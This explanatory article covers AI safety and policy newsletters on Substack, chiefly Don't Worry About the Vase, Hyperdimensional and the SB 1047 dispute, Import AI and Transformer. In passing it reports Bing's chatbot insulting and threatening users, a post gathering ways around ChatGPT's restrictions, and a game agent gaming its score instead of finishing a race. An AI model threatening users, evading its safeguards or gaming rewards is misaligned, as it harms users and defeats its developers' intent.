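# AI safety and AI policy newsletters on Substack, 2022 to 2025

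## How AI risk writing came to Substack

Substack, a company founded in 2017, makes software that publishes a writer's posts on the web and emails them to subscribers. It is free for writers unless they charge their readers, in which case the company keeps 10 percent of the subscription revenue. Between 2022 and 2025, a good deal of the writing on AI risk and AI policy appeared on Substack, written by researchers, journalists, former staff of AI companies and people with no institutional affiliation. Some of it concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The rest covers more immediate matters, such as pending bills or what a new model can do.

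Two other sites, LessWrong and the social network Twitter, stayed important throughout. Much early writing on AI risk appeared on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement interested in how to reason well. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023.

### What each site gave a writer

Substack's basic attraction was email. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime blogger, explained why when he began copying his posts there. People used to follow blogs through RSS, a feed format that needs a separate reading program, but RSS had been fading for more than a decade. Many readers now wanted posts in their inbox, and sending bulk email yourself is a hassle. Writers own their Substack mailing lists and can download the addresses and take them to a rival service, which they can't do with a Twitter following.

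Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. In *Looking Back on Posts From 2022*, he recalled that when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, all the news broke on Twitter while traditional media were useless. He built his long account of the collapse largely from other people's posts.

LessWrong had expert readers who answered in public, and an email newsletter with a few thousand general readers was less likely to get such informed replies. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, began to insult and threaten its users. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected the worst cases in a LessWrong post. In a long comment, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued from public clues that the chatbot was probably an early GPT-4, rushed out with little of the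 training that kept ChatGPT polite. Microsoft confirmed a month later that the chatbot ran on GPT-4.

### Arrivals, 2022 to 2025

Mowshowitz joined Substack early. He was tired of WordPress, his blogging software, and found its new editor nearly unusable. When a Substack representative approached him about moving, he asked his readers what they thought. Most were in favor, though some disliked losing control over the site's look, and one doubted that Substack would keep its promises against censorship under pressure. At the end of 2022, he described that year as his first on Substack. AI Snake Oil, a skeptical newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also began in 2022.

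Organizations followed. AI Impacts (2023), a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers, announced in its newsletter for January to March 2023 that its blog had moved to Substack, where people could easily subscribe. It put its research pages on a wiki at the same time and used Substack only for commentary and news. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, started its AI Safety Newsletter that April for readers with no technical background.

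People with policy experience arrived later. Dean Ball began Hyperdimensional in 2024, and in October of that year Miles Brundage explained on his own Substack why he was leaving OpenAI. Helen Toner started Rising Tide in 2025. People were still moving from older blogs in the middle of that year, when the farewell notice *Migrating to Substack* (2025) closed a blog on neuroscience and AI after 15 years on WordPress. In *Is Substack really bad for the culture of Blogging?*, Jatan quotes a blogger who kept finding abandoned sites with a note that the writer had moved to Substack, and who wished these writers had kept their old blogs as their home.

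### Twitter under Musk

Musk's purchase of Twitter gave writers a reason to want their own mailing lists. Simon Willison (2023) gives the best first-hand account in *Weeknotes*. Willison, a programmer whose blog was turning into one about language models, set up a Substack newsletter when Twitter seemed about to collapse, then left it unused for some months. He sent the first edition on 13 March 2023, two days after mentioning the newsletter at the bottom of a popular post on language models, and by 22 March it had 640 subscribers. These early readers seem to have subscribed for his writing about AI.

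Other writers made similar moves. Dave Karpf wrote in *The best of "The Future, Now, and Then," 2022 edition* that he still posted long Twitter threads but had begun to treat them as drafts for Substack posts, which would not go down with a "sinking ship". Venkatesh Rao reported a sharp jump in subscribers in *State of the Studio 2022* and attributed it to Musk, Substack's own network and what he charged for. Outsiders could not separate those causes, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was also raising interest in AI during the same weeks. Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote in his review of 2022 that Twitter had changed very little and that he had lost no account he cared about.

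On 5 April 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, Substack announced Notes, a feed of short posts much like Twitter's. Twitter then blocked likes, retweets and comments on any tweet with a link to a Substack newsletter, and Substack writers lost the ability to embed tweets in their posts. Engadget's *Twitter blocks interactions on tweets with Substack links* (2023) noted that people could still tweet a link, but nobody could retweet it or reply, even through Twitter's professional tool TweetDeck. The block went by web address, so newsletters with their own domain name escaped it, as did links run through a URL shortener, according to the timeline at Know Your Meme. Mowshowitz's newsletter used an address on Substack's own domain, so the block covered direct links to it.

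Twitter lifted the block within days. While it lasted, it hurt writers of AI digests in two ways, since they relied on tweets for both circulation and material. A commentary in Newcomer's *Substack's Index Fund of Culture (with Chris Best and Hamish McKenzie)* described writers as "stuck in the middle" of a fight between two companies, one of which supplied their income and the other their distribution. Social networks' slower shift toward playing down links probably mattered more. *Migrating to Substack* gives this shift as a reason for the move, because it makes it harder to keep an audience on those networks. Still, few AI writers left Twitter altogether. Mowshowitz asks people who want to reach him privately to use Twitter, LessWrong or email, and advises against Substack's own messaging because it often hides links.

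### One text on several sites: Don't Worry About the Vase

Mowshowitz worked out his weekly format by writing about Covid before he applied it to AI. In his welcome post to new subscribers, he dates his first weekly Covid post to 17 April 2020 and says he did not realize what he was starting. His second most visited post of 2022, on the day of ChatGPT's release, gathered the tricks people were sharing for getting around the chatbot's restrictions. He had assumed nobody else would collect them in one place, and decided to write more posts like it.

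Mowshowitz's first weekly AI issue, *AI #1*, came out in February 2023 and dealt mostly with Bing. He wanted people to be able to follow it without knowing LessWrong or its concepts. He shortened and tidied Hubinger's LessWrong post, added tweets and press reports, and quoted Gwern's comment at length, with his own emphasis in bold. He published the issue on Substack, WordPress and LessWrong. Tweets and forum comments thus reached email readers who might never have visited LessWrong, and the forum comments returned to LessWrong as part of a digest.

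The weekly issue has kept roughly the same structure. Mowshowitz opens with what language models are useful for and where they fail, moves on to everyday harms, new products and deals, and covers catastrophic and existential risk further down. He bolds the most important items in the table of contents and tells readers to skip whatever they don't need. He usually publishes five posts a week, including this one. The others are roundups on subjects such as housing or medicine and longer treatments of a single model, document or dispute, including his posts on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024. His archive for April 2026 has a post for every working day in the week of the 13th, and AI #165 is dated 23 April, so he had missed almost no weeks in more than three years.

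The copies are complete, but they are not equivalent. Mowshowitz treats the Substack version as primary. Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, told LessWrong readers that theirs was a full copy of everything on Substack. An archived WordPress copy of *AI #1* opens with the same text. What a reader gets in each place differs mainly in corrections and company:

- An email arrives at once and then never changes. Mowshowitz writes quickly and often makes corrections after posting, so he advises anyone who wants the accurate version to click through to the website.
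- The LessWrong copy comes with the forum's comments. Under AI #1 one reader argued that Bing Chat would make a good "model organism" of misalignment, a specimen that researchers could study to learn how a system comes to act against its makers' wishes. But the copy can lag. While Mowshowitz was still revising that issue, his note on LessWrong sent readers to Substack for the newest text until he could import it again.
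- WordPress keeps the old site going for those who prefer it, with a comment section of its own. The cost is that discussion of one post splits into three, and someone reading in one place may miss an objection raised in another.

Good comments can lead a writer to revise a post. After Mowshowitz criticized the tactics of an AI that played the board game Diplomacy, the man who built it disputed the example in the comments. Mowshowitz played a game against some bots, added the other side of the story to his post and later decided that he had held the AI to too high a standard.

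Other people also make audio editions of Mowshowitz's posts. The Nonlinear Library ran LessWrong posts, including his, through text-to-speech software. A listener who goes by Askwho makes a more laborious version, giving each person quoted a consistent AI voice and transcribing the text in screenshots so that it is read aloud too. *A Note from Your DWATV Audio Producer* gives the length of the hundredth AI issue as 2 hours and 17 minutes and asks listeners to help cover the cost of the voices through a separate paid subscription. One listener replied that audio was a primary way of taking in the posts. Mowshowitz lets anyone reprint his work if they name him and link to the original.

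All of Mowshowitz's newsletter is free to read. Paid subscribers get nothing extra, and he asks people to pay only if they want to give him money and can afford to. At the end of 2022 he wrote that free subscriptions were growing steadily, but that subscription revenue was flat at a low level and would not become his main source of funds any time soon. He also sells his time at $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or $500 for non-commercial projects that he thinks are worthwhile and fun. Clients can use the hours to commission a post. His first commission was his 2022 response to "AGI Ruin", a well-known list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and it came about because several people thought his views were worth paying for.

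He considers himself a journalist but acknowledges that he can't fully check facts while publishing this quickly and for free, so he marks his doubts about a source and relies on readers to report mistakes. He says he also notices when subscribers leave, although most of his income comes from elsewhere. He reliably loses some when he posts about games, and he has almost stopped writing those posts.

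### How recommendations link the newsletters

Substack also began to supply readers itself. In April 2022 it launched recommendations, which let writers choose other newsletters to suggest to their readers. New subscribers see these suggestions while signing up and can join them on the spot. The suggestions also appear on the newsletter's home page and in automatic emails. Substack (2022) reported that its network brought in about 10 percent of new free subscriptions in January 2022 and 40 percent by the end of the year, with recommendations alone accounting for 20 percent. In February 2024, *Upgrading Substack's recommendation network* (McKenzie and Monga, 2024) put the network's share at half of all new subscriptions and a quarter of new paid ones. Substack also removed a limit of three suggestions on the sign-up screen. These are the company's own figures about a feature it was promoting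 to writers, so they are better evidence of a trend than of its exact size.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends twelve publications, including Rising Tide, Transformer, Epoch AI, Brundage's newsletter, the AI Futures Project, the blog of the safety group Redwood Research and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's Substack. Most are by people who expect very powerful AI and worry about it. Herbie Bradley, who writes AI Pathways, recommends six, including Hyperdimensional, ChinaTalk, Inference and Anton Leicht's Threading the Needle, which covers the political economy of AI.

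The two lists share no titles, although both come from people writing about where AI is going. Forethought mostly recommends researchers on AI risk to new subscribers, while Bradley recommends more writing about governance, China and politics. Two lists are too few to map the network, but they fit a complaint in Celia Ford's December 2025 Transformer article, "The perils of AI safety's insularity", about researchers who had built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside academia. Forethought's list isn't closed, though, since it also includes SemiAnalysis, on the chip industry, and Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast. Don't Worry About the Vase is on neither list, so a newsletter can become well known in this field without everyone recommending it.

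### Subscribers, readers and estimates

Recommendations also make subscriber counts harder to interpret. In Sacra's *Justin Gage, founder of Technically, on how Substack earns its 10% take*, Gage says his newsletter about software took almost a year and a half to reach 10,000 subscribers. Recommendations then brought in another 10,000 in about four months, partly because a default option signed people up. He says most of these new subscribers don't read the newsletter or go on to pay.

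Few audience figures for AI newsletters are public, and those that are come from different dates. Kapoor and the AI Safety Newsletter list subscriber totals on their sign-up pages. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a readership for his newsletter Import AI in his biography. The commercial tracking service Reletter shows chart positions for Don't Worry About the Vase but does not publish its subscriber figure.

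| Newsletter | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Willison's newsletter | 640 subscribers | March 2023 | Willison |
| AI Snake Oil | over 61,000 subscribers | July 2025 | Kapoor |
| Import AI | "read by 70,000 people each week" | February 2026 | Clark |
| AI Safety Newsletter | over 23,000 subscribers | May 2026 | AI Safety Newsletter |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | no public count; 95th and 99th in Substack charts | undated | Reletter |

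The available figures don't show whether Import AI has a bigger audience than AI Snake Oil. Subscriber counts include people who never open the emails. "Read by" should mean actual readers, but Clark doesn't say how he arrived at 70,000, which could be the size of the mailing list, an estimate from opened emails or a total that includes web readers. Transformer's claim to be "read by thousands of AI professionals" is too vague to compare with other newsletters' figures.

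A drop in subscribers can be a good sign. Mediabistro, a media-jobs company, deliberately cut its mailing list from about 104,000 addresses to 68,000 over one winter, and its open rate rose from about 48 to 62 percent. Open rates are also a weak measure of engagement. Mowshowitz estimated in 2022 that perhaps a quarter of users clicked even one link in a very long post, though his posts consist largely of links.

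Third-party services have to rely on publicly visible information, such as chart positions. A newsletter's position depends on what the chart ranks and how the other newsletters on it are doing, so 95th place can't be converted into a number of people. For a writer who cross-posts, even the true subscriber count would leave out people who read on LessWrong or WordPress or listen to the audio.

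## Zvi Mowshowitz and Dean Ball: from the SB 1047 dispute to the White House

Dean Ball started Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on emerging technology and how to govern it, in January 2024. At the time, he worked on state and local policy at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Within weeks he was publicly arguing with Mowshowitz over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, and about fifteen months later he was working on AI policy in the White House.

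### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to developers of "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or likely to perform about as well as such models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the March version, a developer had to determine before training whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury.

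A developer that couldn't rule it out could still train the model, but first needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan. The developer then had to test the model, add safeguards before release, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

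### The February exchange

In his Hyperdimensional post *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball argued that SB 1047 would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", which anyone can download and modify. For his main example, he posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant and asked GPT-4, in broken English, for an email telling employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote one, which a hacker could use for phishing just by adding a malicious link. Ball asked how a developer could rule out such an attack before training the model, when so much depended on the plant's own security. He added that Apple couldn't rule out such misuse of a MacBook.

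The post got attention mostly because Tyler Cowen linked to it on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. Mowshowitz seems to have found it there. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, he went through the bill section by section and judged it a good-faith effort that would do some good. He worried that it was too weak, with loopholes, modest fines and little preparation for models that might threaten humanity's survival. He then treated Ball's post as another of the false alarms that people raise about every proposed AI rule. He wrote that at least one of the two men was "extremely mistaken" about the bill.

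Ball replied the following week in Hyperdimensional with *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He recommended Mowshowitz's newsletter but said that they disagreed profoundly about existential risk and that neither was likely to change the other's mind. He also denied opposing AI regulation in general. He favored reporting requirements for the most capable models and safety standards for AI in particular industries.

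One of Ball's corrections was partly right. Mowshowitz had written that he saw no precautionary rule that applied before training, and Ball quoted the bill's list of things a developer without a safety determination had to do "before initiating training". But the bill didn't require developers to prove a model safe before they started training it. When industry groups later claimed that the bill trapped developers in a catch-22, Senate Judiciary Committee staff answered that a developer only had to find out whether it could make the determination, and that most probably couldn't at that stage.

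### The second wave, spring 2024

The bill attracted fairly little notice until a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack that spring. In April Cowen published an email from Ball under the title *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, with a link to Hyperdimensional. Ball now argued that developers would need to monitor users and be able to cut off their access, which could make it nearly impossible to open-source frontier models. Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, went much further, claiming that the bill concentrated power, "even military power", in a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

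Mowshowitz collected and answered the objections in a very long Q&A on his blog. In May, Asterisk, a magazine close to the effective altruism movement, published a condensed version, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*. In it he pointed out that the Frontier Model Division could not order arrests or block a model's release, because enforcement belonged to the attorney general.

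Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose Substack newsletter Astral Codex Ten has a large following among rationalists, then summarized the case in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He was skeptical at first because he distrusts almost anything from California's legislature, but he ended up supporting the bill. He wrote that many people were lying about its contents or at least heavily misrepresenting them. He also offered to bet that if it passed, no big AI company would leave the state and Meta would not stop releasing open models in the near term.

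The shorter versions reached people who would never have read the Q&A, but the Asterisk article left out an important correction. Mowshowitz quoted the original sentence as Ball's position and did not mention that Ball had conceded in February that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", meaning the large models that other developers build on.

### Would the bill have outlawed new open models?

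Ball argued that a startup that matched the leading models cheaply would still have to comply, because the definition of a covered model included performance as well as computing power. He then argued that a developer could hardly rule out misuse of an open model, because anyone can remove its safeguards.

Mowshowitz replied that at most three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude, might meet the definition, and that none was open. Most open models were also "derivative", or built from an earlier model, and the bill put the duties on the original developer. Ball answered that he was worried about future models. Open models had already caught up with GPT-3.5, and he expected them to catch up with GPT-4. If nobody could release a foundation model, the freedom to build derivatives would be of little use.

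The shutdown requirement caused a separate argument. Some critics thought it covered every copy of a model, which no developer of an open model could manage. The text limited it to copies in a person's "custody, control, or possession", so Mowshowitz concluded that copies downloaded by other people didn't count. Alexander found the wording a little ambiguous but reported that Asterisk had checked with the senator's office, which confirmed the narrower meaning. Even the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis omitted the limit and described a "kill switch" for all copies on all computers.

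Ball was wrong if he meant the open models of early 2024, but his forecast is harder to dismiss. Alexander accepted that the bill would eventually stop companies from open-sourcing models that could make nuclear weapons or hack the power grid, and thought that was probably good. But Ball also worried that developers of harmless models might be unable to show that their models were harmless.

### Was a wrong safety determination perjury?

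Ball wrote in February that a developer who turned out to be wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. In his rebuttal, he said such a developer risked four years in jail and complained that Mowshowitz had not mentioned this.

Mowshowitz answered in Asterisk that California's perjury law applies only to people who know their statement is false, and that prosecutors rarely use it. Alexander said that he signs medical leave forms under penalty of perjury in his own work, and that a mistaken diagnosis doesn't send him to jail.

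Ball himself asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false testimony", but said he chose to interpret the bill as written. His interpretation left out what perjury already meant in California law. Under the March version, a developer that made a good-faith error also remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations.

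Mowshowitz had the better argument, but the claim kept circulating. The tech industry group Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers could face perjury charges for failing to foresee every misuse, and cited an op-ed by Ball in the Orange County Register.

### Should critics assume enforcement to the letter?

The first two disputes partly depended on this one. Mowshowitz thought Ball had imagined the harshest possible reading, enforced with no common sense. He wrote that everyone would be in jail within the week if officials enforced every American law that way.

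Ball saw no other practical way to analyze a new law on a subject with few court cases. He pointed to nuclear power, where he thought strict enforcement had made plants very hard to build, and to federal agencies that had stretched old laws to gain power. Courts might narrow a bad clause, but a startup could go bankrupt waiting for the ruling. If officials use discretion, it matters who they are and what political pressure they are under.

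Neither writer stuck entirely to his own rule for reading the bill. Ball left its broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his first post because he expected a court to narrow it. Mowshowitz trusted courts and regulators to be sensible but still asked for changes to the wording. Senate staff gave Ball some support when they called parts of the text "arguably overly vague" and noted how often it relied on the word "reasonable". Alexander, who backed the bill, also acknowledged that it could be excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it.

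### How the fine-tuning rule changed

Both writers found the derivative-model clause unclear. As written, it could leave the original developer responsible no matter how much training someone else added. Meta might have been responsible for a dangerous model that another company built from Llama, Meta's open model, even if that company supplied most of the computing power. In Asterisk, Mowshowitz proposed that responsibility should pass to the second developer once it used 25 percent as much computation as the original training, or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower.

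The June 5 amendments adopted the 25 percent threshold without the second limit. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz wrote that this was "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". The rule changed twice more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed a version with a fixed number of operations, and in August Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million. The table shows how much further training, or fine-tuning, would make the second developer responsible under each version.

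| Version | Rule | Original model: 10^26 operations | Original model: 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's proposal, May | 25 percent of original computation or 10^26 operations, whichever is lower | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| June 5 amendments | more than 25 percent of original computation | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Assembly committee version, June 18 | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
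| August amendments | 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million | 3 × 10^25, if the cost test is met | 3 × 10^25, if the cost test is met |

All four rules give similar results for a model just over the bill's threshold. For a model ten times larger, responsibility shifts after 3 percent of the original computation under the final rule, but would have shifted after 10 percent under Mowshowitz's. The dollar minimum would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by 2027.

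Assembly staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety even up to that line. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning were enough to start changing a model's behavior. The staff's doubt was close to Ball's objection about open models, although they strongly supported the bill.

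### Did the posts change the bill?

No available source shows that Wiener's office based the June amendments on Mowshowitz's proposal. Mowshowitz noted the resemblance but did not say that the office had taken the idea from him. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had made a similar suggestion, and the center's political arm co-sponsored the bill. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, attributed the amendments to concerns raised by industry groups in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, and quoted Mowshowitz only to explain the 25 percent rule.

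The amendments to SB 1047 matched Ball's criticisms at least as closely as Mowshowitz's, though resemblance doesn't prove influence. The June amendments removed the clause on models with similar performance, which Ball had attacked in February, and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Mowshowitz hated this change and blamed lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims". The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. Cowen and Ball had both warned that a new regulator would look for more things to regulate, but Anthropic had also asked for the division's removal, and the *Guide to SB 1047* credits the company with many of that month's amendments.

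Personal contact may have mattered more at the start. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, Alexander recalls that someone he knows explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously and began thinking about how he could help.

Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 used the posts as reference material. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended Mowshowitz's analysis in *In Support of SB 1047*, while From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, sent readers to Ball for a full list of the changes. The two writers once took the same side, against AB 3211, a California bill aimed at deepfakes. Ball raised the alarm, and Mowshowitz read the bill and agreed that it was terrible. Hardly anyone had objected to it before then, according to the *Guide to SB 1047*.

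### The veto

By August, Mowshowitz thought the bill was much weaker but still well worth passing. Large fines would now apply only after harm or an imminent threat, and developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law. He valued the bill mainly because it would make companies publish their safety plans and test results. He also accused Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of leading a dishonest campaign against it. Transformer reported separately on the bill's opponents. Ball remained opposed and debated a representative of one of the bill's co-sponsors on Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*.

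The bill passed both houses by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Ball's complaint was different. The June amendments had made the bill more open to Newsom's first objection, because they addressed worries about startups by restricting the law to expensive models.

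After the veto, Ball expected further attempts to over-regulate AI and feared that the subject might become a left-wing cause, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute's summary of his "What Comes After SB 1047?" Ball is a member of the institute's board. On a Lawfare podcast with Ball that October, the law professor Kevin Frazier said the bill had become a "litmus test" for membership in the AI safety community.

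### Ball in the White House

Ball became a White House adviser on AI in mid-April 2025. He was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, which came out that July. He left in August.

Hyperdimensional probably helped Ball get to the White House, but it is hard to say how much. He wrote in his first post on SB 1047 that he analyzed state and local policy for a living, and in his rebuttal that he had spent most of his professional life on public policy. So he already had the background for a government job when he started the newsletter. The newsletter gave him a public record on AI, and he has said that much of the early attention came through Cowen's link.

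During 2024 Ball also moved to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where he specialized in AI, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute. Cowen chairs the center. By October Lawfare was describing Ball as a Mercatus fellow who wrote a "popular" newsletter. His newsletter, think tank position and contacts all became useful at about the same time, and his 2024 posts can't show which mattered most to the White House.

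In February 2024 Ball wrote that open-source AI was good for the world in terms of both innovation and safety. The AI Action Plan has a section encouraging open models that makes the innovation argument, noting that startups can adapt such models without depending on a supplier and that businesses can use them without sending out sensitive data. It adds that American open models could become global standards, and it leaves the decision to release a model with its developer. Ball's safety argument is much less prominent in the section. Several senior people in the administration also favored open models, so the section may not owe much to him.

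Although Ball was the plan's main drafter, it left out another of his positions. He had defended reporting requirements for frontier models in his newsletter. President Biden introduced these requirements by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked them in January 2025. The plan has the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, but it doesn't restore the duty to report.

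In July 2026 he took a post at OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047.

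## Import AI, Transformer and Rising Tide: writing for policy readers

Ball eventually joined the government. Three other newsletter writers, with quite different jobs, tried to inform people there from the outside. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, was head of policy at Anthropic, which has a large stake in how governments regulate AI. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, which runs mostly on philanthropic money. Helen Toner, who writes Rising Tide, works at a think tank at Georgetown University.

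### Import AI

Clark was a technology journalist at The Register and Bloomberg before he joined OpenAI, where he became policy director. He began Import AI in 2016, before Substack existed, and kept writing it after he co-founded Anthropic. He must have moved it to Substack later, but he gives no date in either of his own descriptions of the newsletter. He also still posts the issues on his personal site. Clark says he wants to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to many people, which he thinks will help keep society stable.

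A typical issue of *Import AI* summarizes a few research papers and business deals. Most items end with a paragraph called "Why this matters", in which Clark discusses the consequences of the result. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, covered a test of 322 questions about practical virology lab work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. Clark explained that the researchers had dropped questions that too many experts could answer with Google, and concluded that readers should be "sweating nervously". An official with no background in biology could follow the whole item. The issue ends, as usual, with a short science fiction story, in this case about contractors who clear rogue AI agents out of company networks.

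Clark's employer, Anthropic, sometimes appears in the digest. In the same issue, he called the International Energy Agency's forecast for data centers too conservative. As evidence, he first cited Anthropic's submission to the White House, which put the new power needed for training in the United States at about 50 gigawatts by 2027. He named the source and added a Berkeley study that also had high figures, so readers could make allowances, but they were still getting a company's policy submission as part of a research summary.

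The April 28, 2025 issue of Jack Clark's Import AI opened with an essay called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", about people who go into AI policy because they think AI could end the world. Clark thought they often failed to notice how crazy they sounded. He asked readers to imagine an earnest young person with a PhD telling a senior policymaker that something like a god will arrive within two years, when the policymaker is already worried about a land war in Europe, inflation, China and terrorist plots.

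The policymaker first has to learn about AI, which means taking staff away from medical or economic issues that voters care about. The experts then contradict each other. Every available policy also has a price:

- Export controls on chips anger a very large industry and add to international tension.
- A new government institute needs money or staff that other groups also want.
- Voluntary commitments require negotiations with companies that have more people and better information, and critics will say the companies have captured the policymaker.
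- Legislation uses up political favors, and opponents will pick over its effects for years.

If everything works, the policymaker has prevented a disaster that most people never knew about. The expert then returns and says that these steps were the minimum and only bought time. Clark offered no solution. He wrote the essay less for policymakers than for the people who lobby them, including himself.

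### The dispute with David Sacks

Six months later the White House accused Clark's company of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve a company's interests. On October 13, 2025, Clark (2025) published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431*, a talk he had given at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, turning on the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

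Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid". He pointed to Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's latest model, which sometimes acted as though it was aware of being a tool. He also described an experiment that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about at OpenAI in 2016. An AI agent they trained on a boat-racing game learned to keep circling back to the same high-score barrel, setting itself on fire each time and never finishing the race. His other worry was that AI had begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors.

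His policy advice was fairly modest. He wanted companies to listen more to unions, religious leaders and the general public, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, child safety and misbehaving models. He also expected a public crisis, which he said would give policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures.

Clark shared the essay on X. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", quoted Clark's post and attacked Anthropic. In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) quotes him as saying the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

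Clark told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic.

Anthropic answered more fully on October 21, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). The statement mentioned neither Sacks nor the essay, but Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) treated it as a response to Sacks's post. Amodei said that Anthropic would prefer a national standard and had backed California's SB 53 because Congress was too slow. The bill makes the largest developers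 publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers. He also listed the company's work for the administration, including a $200 million defense agreement, and its praise for the AI Action Plan Ball had helped write.

The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about startups, at least for SB 53. As for fear-mongering, Clark and Amodei were writing about badly behaved AI in 2016, years before they had Anthropic to promote, so they probably didn't invent the worry for commercial reasons. But a sincere fear can still be good for business, and the remark about "air cover" would not reassure someone who already suspected a strategy. Sacks was mostly objecting to Anthropic's record on state laws, which Clark never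 mentions in his essay.

### Transformer, from private email to newsroom

Before starting Transformer, Hashim worked at The Economist and ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. For about a year he sent a private weekly summary of AI news to what he called "hundreds of AI professionals". In 2024 he opened it to everyone. According to the launch post, Transformer was aimed specifically at policymakers and people interested in AI policy. He launched it with four of his own articles, including one on Meta's lobbyists and one on racist and sexist statements by Brian Chau, a critic of SB 1047.

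Hashim explained the format later that year to the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*. He wanted the digest to be as comprehensive and as quick to read as possible, so most items get a single sentence and a link, and only the bigger stories get more. He thought newsletters from media organizations relied too heavily on their own articles, and others covered only one area, such as funding deals.

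Transformer's list gives each story a single sentence, so a busy legislative aide could get through it in minutes. An issue of Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase, by contrast, can take more than two hours to listen to, and Clark explains a few papers at some length in Import AI. But a single sentence leaves no room for doubts or counterarguments, so Transformer's readers depend on Hashim's choice of stories and wording unless they click through.

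He used his longer articles partly to write down arguments that people in AI policy knew but had not explained well in public. One was the case for compute thresholds like the one in SB 1047.

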